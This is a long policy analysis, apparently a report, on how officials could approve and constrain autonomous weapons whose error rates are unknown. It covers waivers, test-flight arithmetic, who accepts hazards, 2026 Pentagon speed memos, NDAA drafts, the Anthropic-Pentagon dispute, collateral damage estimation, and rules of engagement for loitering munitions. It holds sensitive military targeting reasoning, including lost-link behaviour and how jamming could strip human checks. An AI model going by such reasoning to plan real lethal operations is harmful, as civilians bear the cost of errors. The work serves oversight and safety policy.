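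- The 2026 act requires written notice within 30 days of each waiver. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, though the Pentagon may add a classified annex.

Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon does not have to notify the committees again if a waiver outlasts its expected duration. They suggest requiring a notice for each extension and regular updates on waivers with no end date. This would be particularly useful for a weapon of unknown reliability, because an emergency can justify using it before testing is complete, but not leaving the testing unfinished indefinitely. A waiver for the munition should therefore list the missing trials and set a deadline for completing them.

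### What "sufficient confidence" can mean

The directive says that testing, training and doctrine should provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated, but gives no number. Before development, however, it requires test plans strict enough for the harm that an unintended engagement could cause. A weapon that could kill forty people by mistake should therefore need stronger evidence than one that could kill two.

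Officials can turn this into a number if they first decide how much harm they would tolerate. For a munition that makes at most one attack per flight:

highest acceptable error rate per flight = tolerated wrongful deaths per flight ÷ deaths per wrong attack

Suppose the people approving a weapon would accept a hypothetical average of no more than 0.02 wrongful deaths per flight. If a wrong attack would kill 2 people, the error rate must be no higher than 1% per flight, and testers need 299 flights without a wrong attack to show that with 95% confidence. If a wrong attack would kill 40 people, the limit falls to 0.05%, and testers need 5,990 such flights. The testing required increases roughly in proportion to the number of people a wrong attack would kill, provided the test flights resemble the real ones.

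Arithmetic cannot settle whether 0.02 is acceptable, because that is a moral and political judgement. Officials may prefer not to write that judgement down, but the number of test flights they accept already implies a figure. An official who approves the larger warhead after 299 clean flights has accepted that the average could be as high as 0.4 deaths per flight.

Officials should also set the limit before the tests begin. If they set it afterwards, they can choose one that the weapon has already met. If a programme planned 5,990 flights but ran out of money after 299, its managers would have an obvious reason to call 299 sufficient.

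When nobody can usefully estimate a weapon's risk, confidence has to come from limits on where it can go, as with the naval munition that searches only empty ocean. Officials would still need evidence that its navigation works and that it falls harmlessly into the sea if it loses track of its position. They should then approve it only for use in empty ocean.

Approving officials can ask the people requesting the weapon which test result would have made them withdraw the request. If they cannot name one, their reasons for wanting the weapon do not depend on the tests, and the record should state those reasons. The need for the weapon may justify accepting a poorly understood risk, but it is not evidence that the risk is small.

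### Who accepts the safety risk

Senior officials decide whether the Pentagon should have the weapon, while other officials accept the hazards that safety engineers have found in it. Military Standard 882E refers to Pentagon acquisition policy for which officials may accept a hazard, which depends on its risk level.

| Risk level | Who accepts it | Must the user's representative formally agree? |
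|---|---|---|
| High | The component acquisition executive, who is the top buying official of a military service or agency | Yes |
| Serious | The programme executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes | Yes |
| Medium | The programme manager | No |
| Low | The programme manager | No |

The user's representative speaks for the forces that will operate the weapon. For tests, the representative is the command responsible for the people and equipment exposed to the risk. The representative must be of similar seniority to the official who accepts the risk, so a junior officer's signature beside an acquisition executive's does not satisfy the rule. The representative takes part throughout the weapon's life, even when the risk level doesn't require formal agreement.

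This arrangement gives soldiers a say about a weapon that might explode on its launcher. It works less well for misidentification, because most of the people exposed to that hazard are truck drivers in another country, and nobody in the procedure represents them. The user's representative may want the munition badly, since an enemy launcher it fails to destroy could fire on the same soldiers. A programme could give the drivers' interests more weight by having the command's civilian-harm staff comment on each High or Serious risk.

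The table also gives programme managers an incentive to rate a hazard Medium rather than Serious when its probability is unknown, because they can accept a Medium hazard themselves but must send a Serious one to the programme executive officer. Even an honest manager may find reasons to prefer Medium. A few hundred flights cannot support a Medium rating for a hazard that could kill someone. A simple remedy is to treat as High every potentially lethal hazard without a supported probability estimate and send it to the acquisition executive, even when the developer has finished all the required software tasks.

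That executive's signature does not replace the senior review, because the directive requires its approvals in addition to those required elsewhere. The senior approval also should not be taken as accepting every hazard. If the three officials approved the munition for desert use in March, and engineers found in April that dust makes it attack water tankers, someone would still have to decide whether to accept that hazard.

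### How Britain assigns the decision

JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's November 2024 directive on dependable AI, covers AI of every kind, not just weapons that select their own targets. It requires defence organisations to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee how they meet the ministry's ethical principles. Teams must assess ethical risks alongside safety and legal ones, and more serious risks go to more senior people.

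The broader scope of the British rules matters for software that only recommends targets. If an operator picks a target from the software's list, the missile fired at it may count as semi-autonomous and be exempt from the American senior review, even though the software chose every candidate. The British rules cover the software because it is AI, regardless of who approves the shot. They are therefore closer to Bondar and Mande's proposal to scrutinize targeting software separately.

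British officials must still rate a risk before they know how far to escalate it, so a confident guess that the risk is low could keep the decision at a low level, as it could in America. The ALARP principle helps somewhat, because a team would struggle to satisfy it after skipping a cheap test that would have measured the risk. But the principle was developed to protect people from a system's hazards, and it does not settle how much danger to civilians a wartime attack may justify.

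### The pressure for speed

Since 2025, Pentagon leaders have increasingly described caution as a danger. In a July 2025 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth let commanders at the level of colonel buy and test small drones, and warned that avoiding risk was now the major risk. In his AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026, he told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", according to Basumallik and colleagues.

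The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, then ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09. It criticizes "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations and tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's client note, suggests that the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons.

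The memorandum also contains requirements that a cautious official could use. Agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust and controllable, and must test it rigorously. Reliability means that a system performs as required under given conditions, and robustness includes maintaining performance outside the conditions it was designed for. It also ordered standard methods within 120 days for testing national-security AI. An official who refuses to approve a munition because nobody has tested it near cement trucks can therefore argue, with some justification, that the president required such testing.

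The 90-day period for updating the directive ended on September 3. No revised directive had appeared publicly by early December 2026, so the January 2023 version is still the one to use unless a unit has received newer orders. Some of the guidance may be secret, since the memorandum also called for a classified annex.

In the autumn, two memos applied this pressure specifically to counter-drone weapons. The first, dated September 28, requires reviewers to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. The memo also makes a task force called JIATF-401 the shared repository of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safeguards for safety reviews of these weapons. That could speed up a review without weakening it, because an engineer assessing a gun for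 one base could start from the hazards already found at another.

The memo also seeks to cut the time for approving software on military networks from months to days or weeks, but only for "tested, validated systems". That is a reasonable place to save time, because if the evidence already exists, further administrative delay doesn't make the weapon safer.

Under the corrected version, dated November 5, officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that completed legal reviews also go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. An earlier version had named a deputy general counsel, who would also have helped coordinate a fielding review. The correction removed that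 line, which didn't necessarily abolish the review but left less written guidance on who coordinates it.

These memos matter most for weapons exempt from the senior review. A supervised gun defending a base against drones can go into service without approval from the three senior officials, so the ordinary safety and legal reviewers may be the last people able to stop it. Under the memos, those reviewers must report a refusal as a risk. As Vincent describes the rules, they require a record of a refusal but not of an approval based on little evidence.

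### What Congress may write into law

The operational test office is one of the bodies that could resist this pressure, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. According to Liang, the Senate Armed Services Committee's June draft of the 2027 defence policy bill would put the existing review process into law and give the office the added job of ensuring that autonomous weapons work as anticipated against enemies who adapt. A smaller office could still set standards, but it would have fewer people to catch gaps in testing, such as a munition tested only in sunshine.

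The committee's draft framework is also more concrete about human judgement than the directive. Weapons would have to let operators supervise them and intervene in or end an attack, include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and record how they selected targets. Read strictly, this could exclude the loitering munition whenever it flies out of radio range, since nobody could supervise it there. But the committee also encourages the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it probably did not intend a general ban on such weapons. Congress should settle the point in the text instead of leaving it to a programme lawyer.

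The committee based most of its wording on a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The text from the Office of Senator Coons (2026) would have the Pentagon categorise each weapon by the level of human judgement needed to reduce risks to its own personnel and to civilians. This could help when a weapon's error rate is unknown, because officials could require an operator to approve every attack until testers had measured the rate, then relax the requirement if the results were good.

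The House draft is lighter. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it would give the Pentagon a year to update the directive and require procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. They also note that the Senate draft does not mention the waiver for urgent need, so it is unclear whether the waiver would survive. If Congress keeps it, the law should specify which requirements the waiver can lift.

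The Senate committee and the Pentagon also each want a new command for autonomous systems. *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that the committee's bill would create one, and Liang lists doctrine and operational use among its duties. The Pentagon is separately setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the deadlines. A single command could spread knowledge of a weapon's faults quickly. But if it promotes the weapons, uses them and writes the doctrine that restricts them, someone outside it should judge the test evidence.

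The bill has moved slowly. On July 14 the Senate voted 50 to 46 to move towards debating it, but the motion needed more votes to pass (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate had only the committee's text (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

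On December 8 the House Armed Services Committee released a version of the FY2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) that Smith (2026) called final in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that both chambers had released versions that day and still differed. The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on standards for networked, autonomous weapons against small drones and on an alternative testing pathway for some programmes. Anyone planning around the Senate committee's June framework should check each provision against the text that Congress enacts, because the framework is not law.

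### A developer who will not vouch for its product

Negotiations over contract terms between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, broke down in February 2026. Anthropic accepted many military uses of its models but refused two: the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough to run such weapons and would endanger troops and civilians. But he also said the weapons might prove important for defence, and that the company had offered to help the Pentagon with research to make the models more reliable.

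The Pentagon insisted on being able to use the models for any lawful purpose. Its officials said they did not want to use them for either of the two purposes, which the law and existing policy already restricted, and that a private company should not dictate military decisions. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the government's actions in court.

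The Pentagon and Anthropic were partly arguing about different things, and both can be right. The Pentagon has a strong case that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how the country fights. A commander who plans a defence around a system also needs to know that its supplier cannot withdraw it during a battle. But authority to use a weapon does not make the weapon reliable, and Anthropic has a strong case that a developer should not have to support a use for which it believes its product is unfit.

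The developer's warning is evidence for the officials who approve weapons. Developers know things about their models that an outside tester may not discover, and a company that turns down business has less reason to exaggerate its product's quality. A supplier's willingness to sell is hardly evidence. The warning is not conclusive, however, because the company may also be protecting its reputation, and officials can learn little about a munition's small recognition program from a general statement about language models.

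The White House's June memorandum addresses the dispute by telling agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system on which troops depend. That is sensible for weapons, since a hidden off switch is another way for them to fail. The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for testing. Crowell & Moring reads this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

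Suppliers that stop setting limits may also stop giving warnings. Suppose a contractor's engineers learn that their seeker confuses ambulances with command vehicles. If the company fears that saying so will look like obstruction, it may bury the finding in an appendix. The Pentagon could prevent this by requiring a signed statement of known weaknesses with every request for approval, and by promising not to count an honest statement against the company. The senior officials could then overrule the developer, giving written reasons.

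Replacing the supplier doesn't solve the technical problem either. If the Pentagon swaps one company's model for another's, tests of the first model provide little evidence about the second. A more willing supplier can agree to a contract without the disputed limits, but officials will still need the missing trials.

### When delay is a real risk

Waiting for evidence can cost lives. Suppose, with invented figures, that a front-line base has a 1 in 50 chance each week of a drone attack that would kill 10 people, and that a new automatic gun would stop half of such attacks. Each week without the gun then costs an average of 0.1 lives:

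(1 ÷ 50) × 0.5 × 10 = 0.1

The gun might also shoot down the wrong aircraft. If that would kill 2 people in a light plane, using the gun saves lives on average as long as this happens less than once every 20 weeks. If airliners carrying 100 people pass within range, the limit is once every 1,000 weeks.

Testers can look for such mistakes without endangering anyone by letting the gun track aircraft with its firing circuit disconnected and recording what it would have shot. To show with 95% confidence that the weekly error rate is below 1 in 20, they need 59 weeks of operation without an error, which ten guns at ten similar bases could complete in six weeks. For the airliner limit of 1 in 1,000, the same ten guns would need almost six years.

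During the six-week trial, the ten bases would lose an average of 6 lives to attacks that the guns could have stopped. Leaving these deaths out of the decision would be a serious mistake. The bases could reduce the loss by connecting the guns and having an operator approve each shot, if the operators had enough time to judge. Where airliners pass overhead, that may for years be the only sensible way to use the guns.

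The same calculation can give a very different result at a base in the United States. If the weekly chance of a deadly drone attack is 1 in 50,000, the six-week delay at ten bases leads to an average of 0.006 deaths. The gun would also have to be much safer to be worth using, mistakenly attacking a light plane less than once in 20,000 weeks. The autumn memos cover domestic bases, where officials may find it harder to justify urgency than at the front.

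The calculation of the "risk of inaction" was also based on the gun stopping half of all attacks, but nobody knows that figure for an untested gun either. Trials that would show how often it fires at the wrong aircraft would also help show how often it misses a drone. Treating the danger of firing as unproven while taking the protection for granted applies a different standard of evidence to each.

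A useful record of a delay would therefore list the threat, the evidence that the weapon works, the protection already available, the time needed for the missing test and the reason for the delay. A senior official can weigh an entry such as "Three armed drones this month, jammer ineffective, test takes nine days", but not one that reads only "Request denied: risk of inaction". The second entry puts the burden on the reviewer to prove that the weapon is dangerous, which is impossible if nobody has measured its error rate. The weapon could then go into service because its risk is unknown, even though that is why it should have been tested.

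Officials often have options between full approval and a long delay. They could approve the loitering munition now for an empty stretch of desert, order the trials with cement trucks, and refuse its use on the highway until the results arrive. If all the launchers are on the highway, the refusal means the munition cannot be used against them in the meantime. The official who signs the refusal should record that disadvantage as carefully as an official who signs an approval records the risk to the drivers.

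## Writing rules of engagement that limit the possible harm

Once officials have approved the loitering munition for some uses, a commander's staff writes the rules for a particular operation. For ordinary weapons, some of those rules depend on numerical estimates. For example, American planners estimate how many civilians a strike would hurt, and that number can determine who must approve the strike.

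### How ordinary rules use numbers

The method is called collateral damage estimation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), since replaced by a later edition, explains in detail how it works.

Analysts start with a table of radii, which weapons specialists derive from test firings, combat observations and computer models. At the first three of the method's five levels, a radius marks the distance at which a person standing unprotected in the open has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. Analysts draw the radius around the target and look for civilians and civilian buildings inside it. If they find none, the estimate is low, and the method supports an attack under that level's restrictions. Otherwise they move to the next level and try to shrink the danger area, for example by setting the fuse so that the bomb bursts underground.

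If civilian buildings are still inside the area at the fifth level, analysts estimate the casualties in each one:

estimated casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25, depending on the weapon, the fuse and the building's position. In an invented example, 2,000 square feet of a shop lie in the outer part of the area, where the factor is 0.25, and the shop holds 10 people per 1,000 square feet by day and 1 by night. The estimate is 5 casualties by day and 0.5 by night, which analysts round up to 1. If the rules of engagement set a cutoff of 2 civilian casualties, the unit may attack only at night. If the estimate exceeded the cutoff at all hours, the defence secretary or the president would have to approve the strike, unless they had delegated that decision.

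The Pentagon reportedly removed the civilian casualty cutoff from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argued in Defense Daily that without such a number, nothing forces commanders to discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable. The Pentagon says its estimation process is rigorous.

### When the numbers are missing

The calculation assumes that the weapon doesn't malfunction and that it hits the target the planners chose. It leaves out civilians whose movements nobody can predict, such as people driving past. The analysis can continue only after someone has positively identified the target, yet according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. The method therefore accounts for the blast around the right target much better than for the risk of attacking the wrong one.

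The main worry with the loitering munition is misidentification. If its warhead's radius has been measured well, as it may have been, analysts could correctly rate a strike on a lone launcher as low risk, but the commander still would not know how likely the munition is to attack a cement truck by mistake. Analysts also cannot draw the radius around the target in advance, because nobody knows where the munition will attack.

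The staff can, however, measure the radius outward from each house, school and other civilian object instead of from the target, as the method allows for moving targets. They mark the ground inside each radius as a place where a strike would endanger civilians, and can then forbid attacks there. This map is equally valid however well the munition recognises launchers.

The method also has a sensible way of handling incomplete data. Its first level uses a single radius large enough for nearly any conventional weapon in the US inventory, and analysts move to smaller radii as they refine the analysis. Rules for an autonomous weapon can follow the same practice. If nobody knows how often the weapon fails, the staff should assume that it will fail and limit what a failure can do:

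worst-case deaths = attacks allowed × most people one attack could kill

If a unit may launch five munitions, and each could kill at most four people in the permitted area, the worst case is 20 deaths, even if every attack hits the wrong thing. This can be calculated without knowing the error rate, but it holds only if the limits still work when the recognition software is wrong.

### Target, area and time

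A limit on **target types** is often the weakest, because it usually relies on the software whose error rate is unknown. An order to attack only launchers does not protect a cement truck that the software misclassifies as a launcher. The limit is stronger when the weapon checks for a simple, distinctive feature. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), written by former deputy defence secretary Robert Work for the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the example of CAPTOR, a Cold War sea mine containing a torpedo. CAPTOR listened for submarines and ignored surface ships. There were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the mines were.

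On land, a rule could require the munition to detect a military radar signal before it attacks. The military drawback is that launchers without a working radar would escape. The rule would also fail if the enemy put a cheap transmitter on a civilian truck.

*A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph (Deveraux, 2026), suggests that the Pentagon could forbid autonomous attacks on people and on wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones. That would protect the cement trucks, but also any launcher on wheels. In a much looser example from the monograph, munitions watching an enemy supply route might attack any group of three or more vehicles, or any bulk fuel carrier. That rule would also allow attacks on three aid trucks in a line or a tanker on its way to a village petrol station.

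A limit on **area** works even if the weapon misidentifies targets, provided that its navigation works. How much the limit hampers an attack depends on how quickly the target moves. If a launcher leaves a known position at 60 kilometres per hour, it could be anywhere within 10 kilometres after 10 minutes, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After 20 minutes the area is four times as large. A commander who sets a small area must therefore send the weapon quickly or accept that the launcher may have left.

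After the 1991 Gulf War, the American military developed the LOCAAS, a small autonomous munition, to find missile launchers that fired and then drove away. According to CNAS, it could search 62 square miles, or about 160 square kilometres. A launcher driving at 60 kilometres per hour from the centre of a circle that size could leave it in just over seven minutes. The munition passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders worried about unintended engagements, especially with larger search areas or longer missions.

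An area limit fails if jamming or false satellite signals cause the munition to miscalculate its position. The staff should therefore leave a margin between the permitted area and the nearest town, based on how far the munition could drift before it shuts down.

Time limits are easier to enforce, since a timer can end the search and the munition will stop anyway when its fuel runs out. They also shorten the gap between the last check of the area and the attack. However, a launcher crew can hide under a bridge until the munition expires. A limit on each flight also achieves little if the unit keeps sending replacements, because the same road may then have a munition above it all day. The order should therefore limit the duration of the whole operation. It should also specify where an expired munition goes, since one that destroys itself above a house creates a new hazard.

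### How many attacks to allow

Suppose that testers have watched 300 independent attacks, all on the right target, which puts the upper bound on the error rate at 1% per attack by the method used for the truck trials. If each attack in the operation is also independent, the chance of at least one wrong attack is at most:

20 attacks: 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

5 attacks: 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5%

A commander who wants to keep the chance near 5% can therefore cap the number of attacks at five, but the force will then destroy fewer launchers. If each attack has a 60% chance of destroying a launcher, five attacks would destroy three on average, while 20 would destroy 12.

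The 5% figure is valid only in conditions like those of the trials. Any of these changes would void it if the trials did not cover it:

- more civilian trucks for each launcher
- night, rain, heavy dust or a low sun
- new kinds of vehicle, such as cement trucks
- jamming or decoys
- a different seeker or a new version of the software
- several munitions searching at once

The number of trucks is easy to overlook, but on the highway with 500 trucks, traffic alone could raise the share of wrong attacks to about half. A 1% bound from a quiet desert therefore does not apply there.

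Once the bound is void, the chance of a wrong attack could be anything up to 100%, but the cap still limits the number of wrong attacks to five. A cap is therefore useful even when testers cannot give a bound.

If the 1% bound holds for each attack, the chance of at least one error in five attacks cannot exceed 5%, however closely a shared flaw links the errors. But the flaw may cause all the errors on the same day, so a unit that needs 20 attacks should make them in groups of five and review the results after each group. The total chance of an error is still up to 18%, but the reviews let someone stop the operation before the weapon repeats the mistake.

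Caps on attacks can fail through bad counting. Three units that each have permission for five attacks can make 15 between them, which raises the chance of an error to 14%. The order should set one total and name the person who keeps the count. When munitions fly out of radio range, that person has to count launches, because the attacks may go unseen. An enemy can also use up the cap with cheap decoys, and the commander must then choose between stopping and asking for a higher cap.

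### Civilians nearby and human approval

A rule that forbids launches when civilians are present protects them however the munition behaves, as long as somebody keeps checking for them. Under the 2015 method, analysts had to warn the commander of extra risk if they could not use images less than 90 days old. Images that old may be recent enough for buildings, but not for traffic, which changes within minutes.

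The staff can work out how often to check. If cars travel at up to one kilometre per minute and there are none within 10 kilometres of the box, the first car could arrive in 10 minutes. Checks every five minutes would leave at least five minutes to abort. They require an observation aircraft over enemy territory, which the enemy may shoot down or treat as a warning. The rule fails if people are already inside a barn or under trees when the watch begins. An enemy who learns of the rule can also protect launchers by parking them beside a market.

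Requiring a human to confirm each attack is the most direct check on a weapon that misidentifies targets. CNAS opposes making this mandatory and cites the CBU-105, an air-dropped weapon that releases 40 small munitions, each able to select its own armoured vehicle. The munitions strike within seconds, so confirming every attack would require 40 operators. Robert Work adds that a strict rule could push commanders towards unguided weapons that kill more civilians.

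This is a good argument about the CBU-105, but it is weak for a munition that searches for an hour and attacks once. One operator could check its choice of target, if the radio link works and the launcher stays in place long enough. When the error rate is unknown, that check may be worth the delay.

Having an operator confirm each target does not guarantee that the target is correct. Work cites an analysis in which misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces in Afghanistan, and people made most of those mistakes. Operators may also accept whatever the machine proposes, a tendency known as automation bias. An operator who rejects nine out of ten wrong choices reduces a 1% error rate to 0.1%, but one who sees only the same blurred picture as the software may reject far fewer. Having the operator judge the picture before seeing the software's label would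 help.

### When the link drops

The order must also cover a munition that **loses contact** with its operator. *Navigating the Minefield* (Bell, 2025), a paper by a US Army colonel on a War College fellowship, generally favours not attacking in that case. It would allow exceptions for specific situations that commanders had vetted beforehand, within tight limits of place and time, and with a fail-safe such as returning to base or shutting down.

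Requiring a weapon to stop when it loses its communications link has a serious military drawback, because the enemy can then defeat it with a jammer. Places with heavy jamming are also where commanders most want weapons that need no link. Deveraux would accept more risk here and describes munitions that continue on their own over enemy supply routes when communications fail.

The opposite default also gives the enemy some control over the weapon. If the munition normally needs approval but attacks freely after losing its link, the enemy can remove the human check by jamming the link, perhaps just as a bus convoy passes. Bell's default is better for a munition with an unknown error rate. A commander could still make an exception for a box with no civilians in it, where the missing check matters less. The order should also cover what happens if the link drops after an operator has approved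 a target but before the munition strikes.

### Precedents in air defence

Air-defence units already have a short way of limiting when crews may fire. *Machines Under Command*, an opinion article from The American Mind, the Claremont Institute's online magazine, summarises the three weapon control statuses:

- Weapons hold: fire only in self-defence or on a specific order.
- Weapons tight: fire only at targets positively identified as hostile.
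- Weapons free: fire at any target not positively identified as friendly.

A commander can give different units different weapons control statuses and change them as the threat changes. A battery might be "weapons free" during a missile raid and go back to "weapons tight" when friendly aircraft return.

Crews using the Aegis system on US Navy ships can program the conditions for firing in advance. For example, with invented figures, a rule might cover any object that approaches the ship at more than 600 knots, below 500 feet, without a friendly identification signal. In its most automatic modes, Aegis can engage whatever meets the conditions unless an operator intervenes. Deveraux argues that the important human decisions come earlier, when people set the conditions, position the weapon and switch it on, since an incoming missile may leave only seconds to override the weapon.

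The Aegis rules rely on radar measurements such as speed, height and direction. A sea-skimming missile differs from an airliner in all three. A launcher and a cement truck can drive down the same road at the same speed, so the munition has no equally simple test to tell them apart. Its rules can still take the same form as the Aegis rules, with position, time and radio signals as conditions.

The Aegis record also shows that human crews do not prevent every error. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. CNAS attributes this to commanders overloaded by simultaneous threats, and suggests that better automation might have prevented it. That is possible, but the incident is a stronger argument for using software to inform the crew than for letting software fire.

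### Should the statuses cover all autonomous weapons?

The American Mind proposes that commanders choose a weapons control status for autonomous weapons according to how hard it is to tell targets from civilians. The status might be weapons free or weapons tight in a declared conflict zone in the Taiwan Strait. In central Tehran it would be weapons hold, and a person would authorise each attack.

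The proposal has advantages. Troops already know the terms, an order takes seconds to send, and a named officer is responsible for each status. The article also argues that anyone who trusts commanders to set these statuses for human crews should trust them to do so for machines. But a commander with years of experience of how crews behave under weapons tight may have no experience of how the munition behaves.

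The larger difficulty is that a target can be "identified" wrongly. If a munition's software scores a cement truck above its threshold for a launcher, it treats the truck as a positively identified launcher. Weapons tight therefore adds little protection when nobody knows how often such identifications are wrong. Weapons free is worse on land, since almost no civilian truck carries a device that identifies it as friendly. Taken literally, that status would permit attacks on every truck without one, though the law of war would still forbid them.

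An uncluttered setting may also be harder for software than for people. A sailor can easily tell a ferry from a frigate in clear weather, but that does not show that the munition can. The Taiwan Strait is a busy shipping route in peacetime, so someone would have to check that the civilian ships had left.

The statuses also leave out area, duration, lost links and the number of attacks. A commander cannot change the status of a munition that has flown out of radio range, so the status at launch applies until the munition lands or explodes.

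The weapons control statuses work best as the first line of a longer order. For a weapon without an error rate supported by evidence, the default should be hold. Tight could be allowed where the area has no civilians, or where trials have produced a bound on the error rate that fits the mission. Free should never be allowed on land. Since hold still permits self-defence, the order should also specify whether a unit under fire may launch the munition outside its permitted box.

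### Three proposals for doctrine

The 2021 principles, the War College monograph and the fellow's paper all find current Pentagon policy too vague about how to use these weapons. They disagree mainly about how much control humans must keep after launch.

| | CNAS | Deveraux | Bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| When is human judgement sufficient? | When a person deliberately decides to start a lawful attack | When a trained and certified staff has planned a lawful attack | When people understand the situation and the weapon, can intervene, and remain accountable |
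| What must users know? | Expected performance, the target and the surroundings | How to plan for and operate the weapon | The weapon's limits and how it reaches its decisions |
| Is supervision after launch required? | No, it depends on the mission | No, it depends on the mission | Generally yes, with a strong presumption against fully autonomous use |
| What if the link drops? | The weapon may finish within its authorised limits | The weapon may continue in some missions | The weapon generally does not attack, with narrow exceptions |

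Under the sixth of CNAS's seven principles, a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack meets the standard of appropriate judgement. That principle alone would allow a commander who knew almost nothing about a munition to launch it. The fourth principle is stricter because it requires anyone who authorises an attack to have sufficient information about the weapon's expected performance, its target and its surroundings. A commander who doesn't know the weapon's error rate may not meet this requirement, unless the surroundings are so empty that the rate hardly matters. The fourth principle should therefore come first in any doctrine for poorly understood weapons.

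Deveraux offers the most practical detail. The monograph bases its framework on certification, authority, restrictions and accountability, and includes a planning checklist that covers flight paths, engagement areas, permitted targets and how long a weapon may operate without human contact. The level of command that could authorise a launch would depend on the weapon and the theatre. A division or joint task force might control weapons that search deep in enemy territory, while a brigade or battalion could release less controversial ones. This is a sensible way to avoid sending every request to the defence secretary.

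The certification proposal is also useful, but training staff cannot establish a weapon's unknown error rate. Certified staff could plan perfectly and still send the munition over kinds of traffic it was never tested against. The monograph also argues that a human is always in the loop, because people design, task and launch every weapon. The same is true of a landmine, so this does not help a commander tell a careful launch from a careless one.

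Deveraux prefers a list of forbidden actions to a list of permitted ones, so that commanders keep room to adapt. That is reasonable for a well-understood weapon, but a list of permitted actions is safer when the error rate is unknown, because whoever writes a list of forbidden actions has to foresee every way the weapon could go wrong. If they leave cement trucks off the list, for example, the weapon may search for targets among them.

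Bell's paper puts the most weight on control after launch. It divides drones into three grades, with stricter controls as autonomy increases. The grades' names could confuse a staff officer because they conflict with the terms in Directive 3000.09. Bell's "human-supervised" drone needs approval for each attack, which makes it semi-autonomous under the directive. Bell's "semi-autonomous" drone attacks within preset limits while an operator watches, which would generally make it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon under the directive. An order should describe what the operator does rather than rely on either label.

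Bell also wants operators to be able to understand how the weapon reaches its decisions. This would be valuable, but Deveraux doubts that it will always be feasible, and even a clear explanation would not show how often the weapon makes mistakes.

Militaries may abandon limits written in peacetime once they are at war, as the history in Bell's paper shows. Before the First World War, warships were supposed to stop merchant ships and see to their crews' safety before sinking them. Germany abandoned the practice in 1915 under the pressure of a British blockade, cut back its attacks after an international outcry, and resumed them in 1917. Between the wars, the United States supported restoring the rules, but it then waged unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. Limits on autonomous weapons will face the same pressure, so a staff should program as many as possible into the munition and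 require a senior officer's approval to loosen them.

### A specimen rule

An order for the desert mission, with invented details, might read:

> **Loitering munition: weapons tight, 14 March, 0900 to 1100**
>
> Attack only missile launchers, and only inside the box on the map. Program the box, the finishing time and the disposal area into each munition before launch. Ask brigade headquarters before launching more than five in total. Before each launch, a drone crew must confirm that there are no civilians in the box or within 10 kilometres of it, and must check again every five minutes. If civilians enter this zone, or the crew can no longer see it, abort every munition in the air. Set each munition to fly to the disposal area and disarm itself if it loses its link for 30 seconds. Do not launch in rain or heavy dust, when the enemy is jamming or using decoys, or with any software except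 version 4.2. These limits still apply if you come under attack, so use your other weapons for self-defence.

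## How a commander decides whether to accept the remaining risk

The specimen order confines the loitering munition to a box with no civilians in it, but a car could still enter without the drone crew noticing, or the munition's navigation could fail. Before the order goes out, someone has to decide whether the mission is worth that remaining risk. The U.S. Army's *Risk Management* (2021) describes the procedure its commanders use, whether for artillery fire or a road march.

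### The Army's five steps

1. **Identify the hazards.** The staff look for them in the mission, the enemy, the terrain and weather, the troops, the time available and the civilians in the area.
2. **Assess the hazards.** They estimate how probable and how severe each harm is, and a matrix turns the two estimates into a risk level.
3. **Develop controls and make risk decisions.** They propose safeguards and rate each hazard again as if the safeguards were in place. The commander then accepts or refuses the risk that remains.
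4. **Implement the controls.** Leaders put the safeguards into orders, briefings and training.
5. **Supervise and evaluate.** Leaders check that troops keep to the safeguards and that the safeguards work.

The staff do all this in writing when they have enough time, but during a fight a commander may do it mentally in a few seconds.

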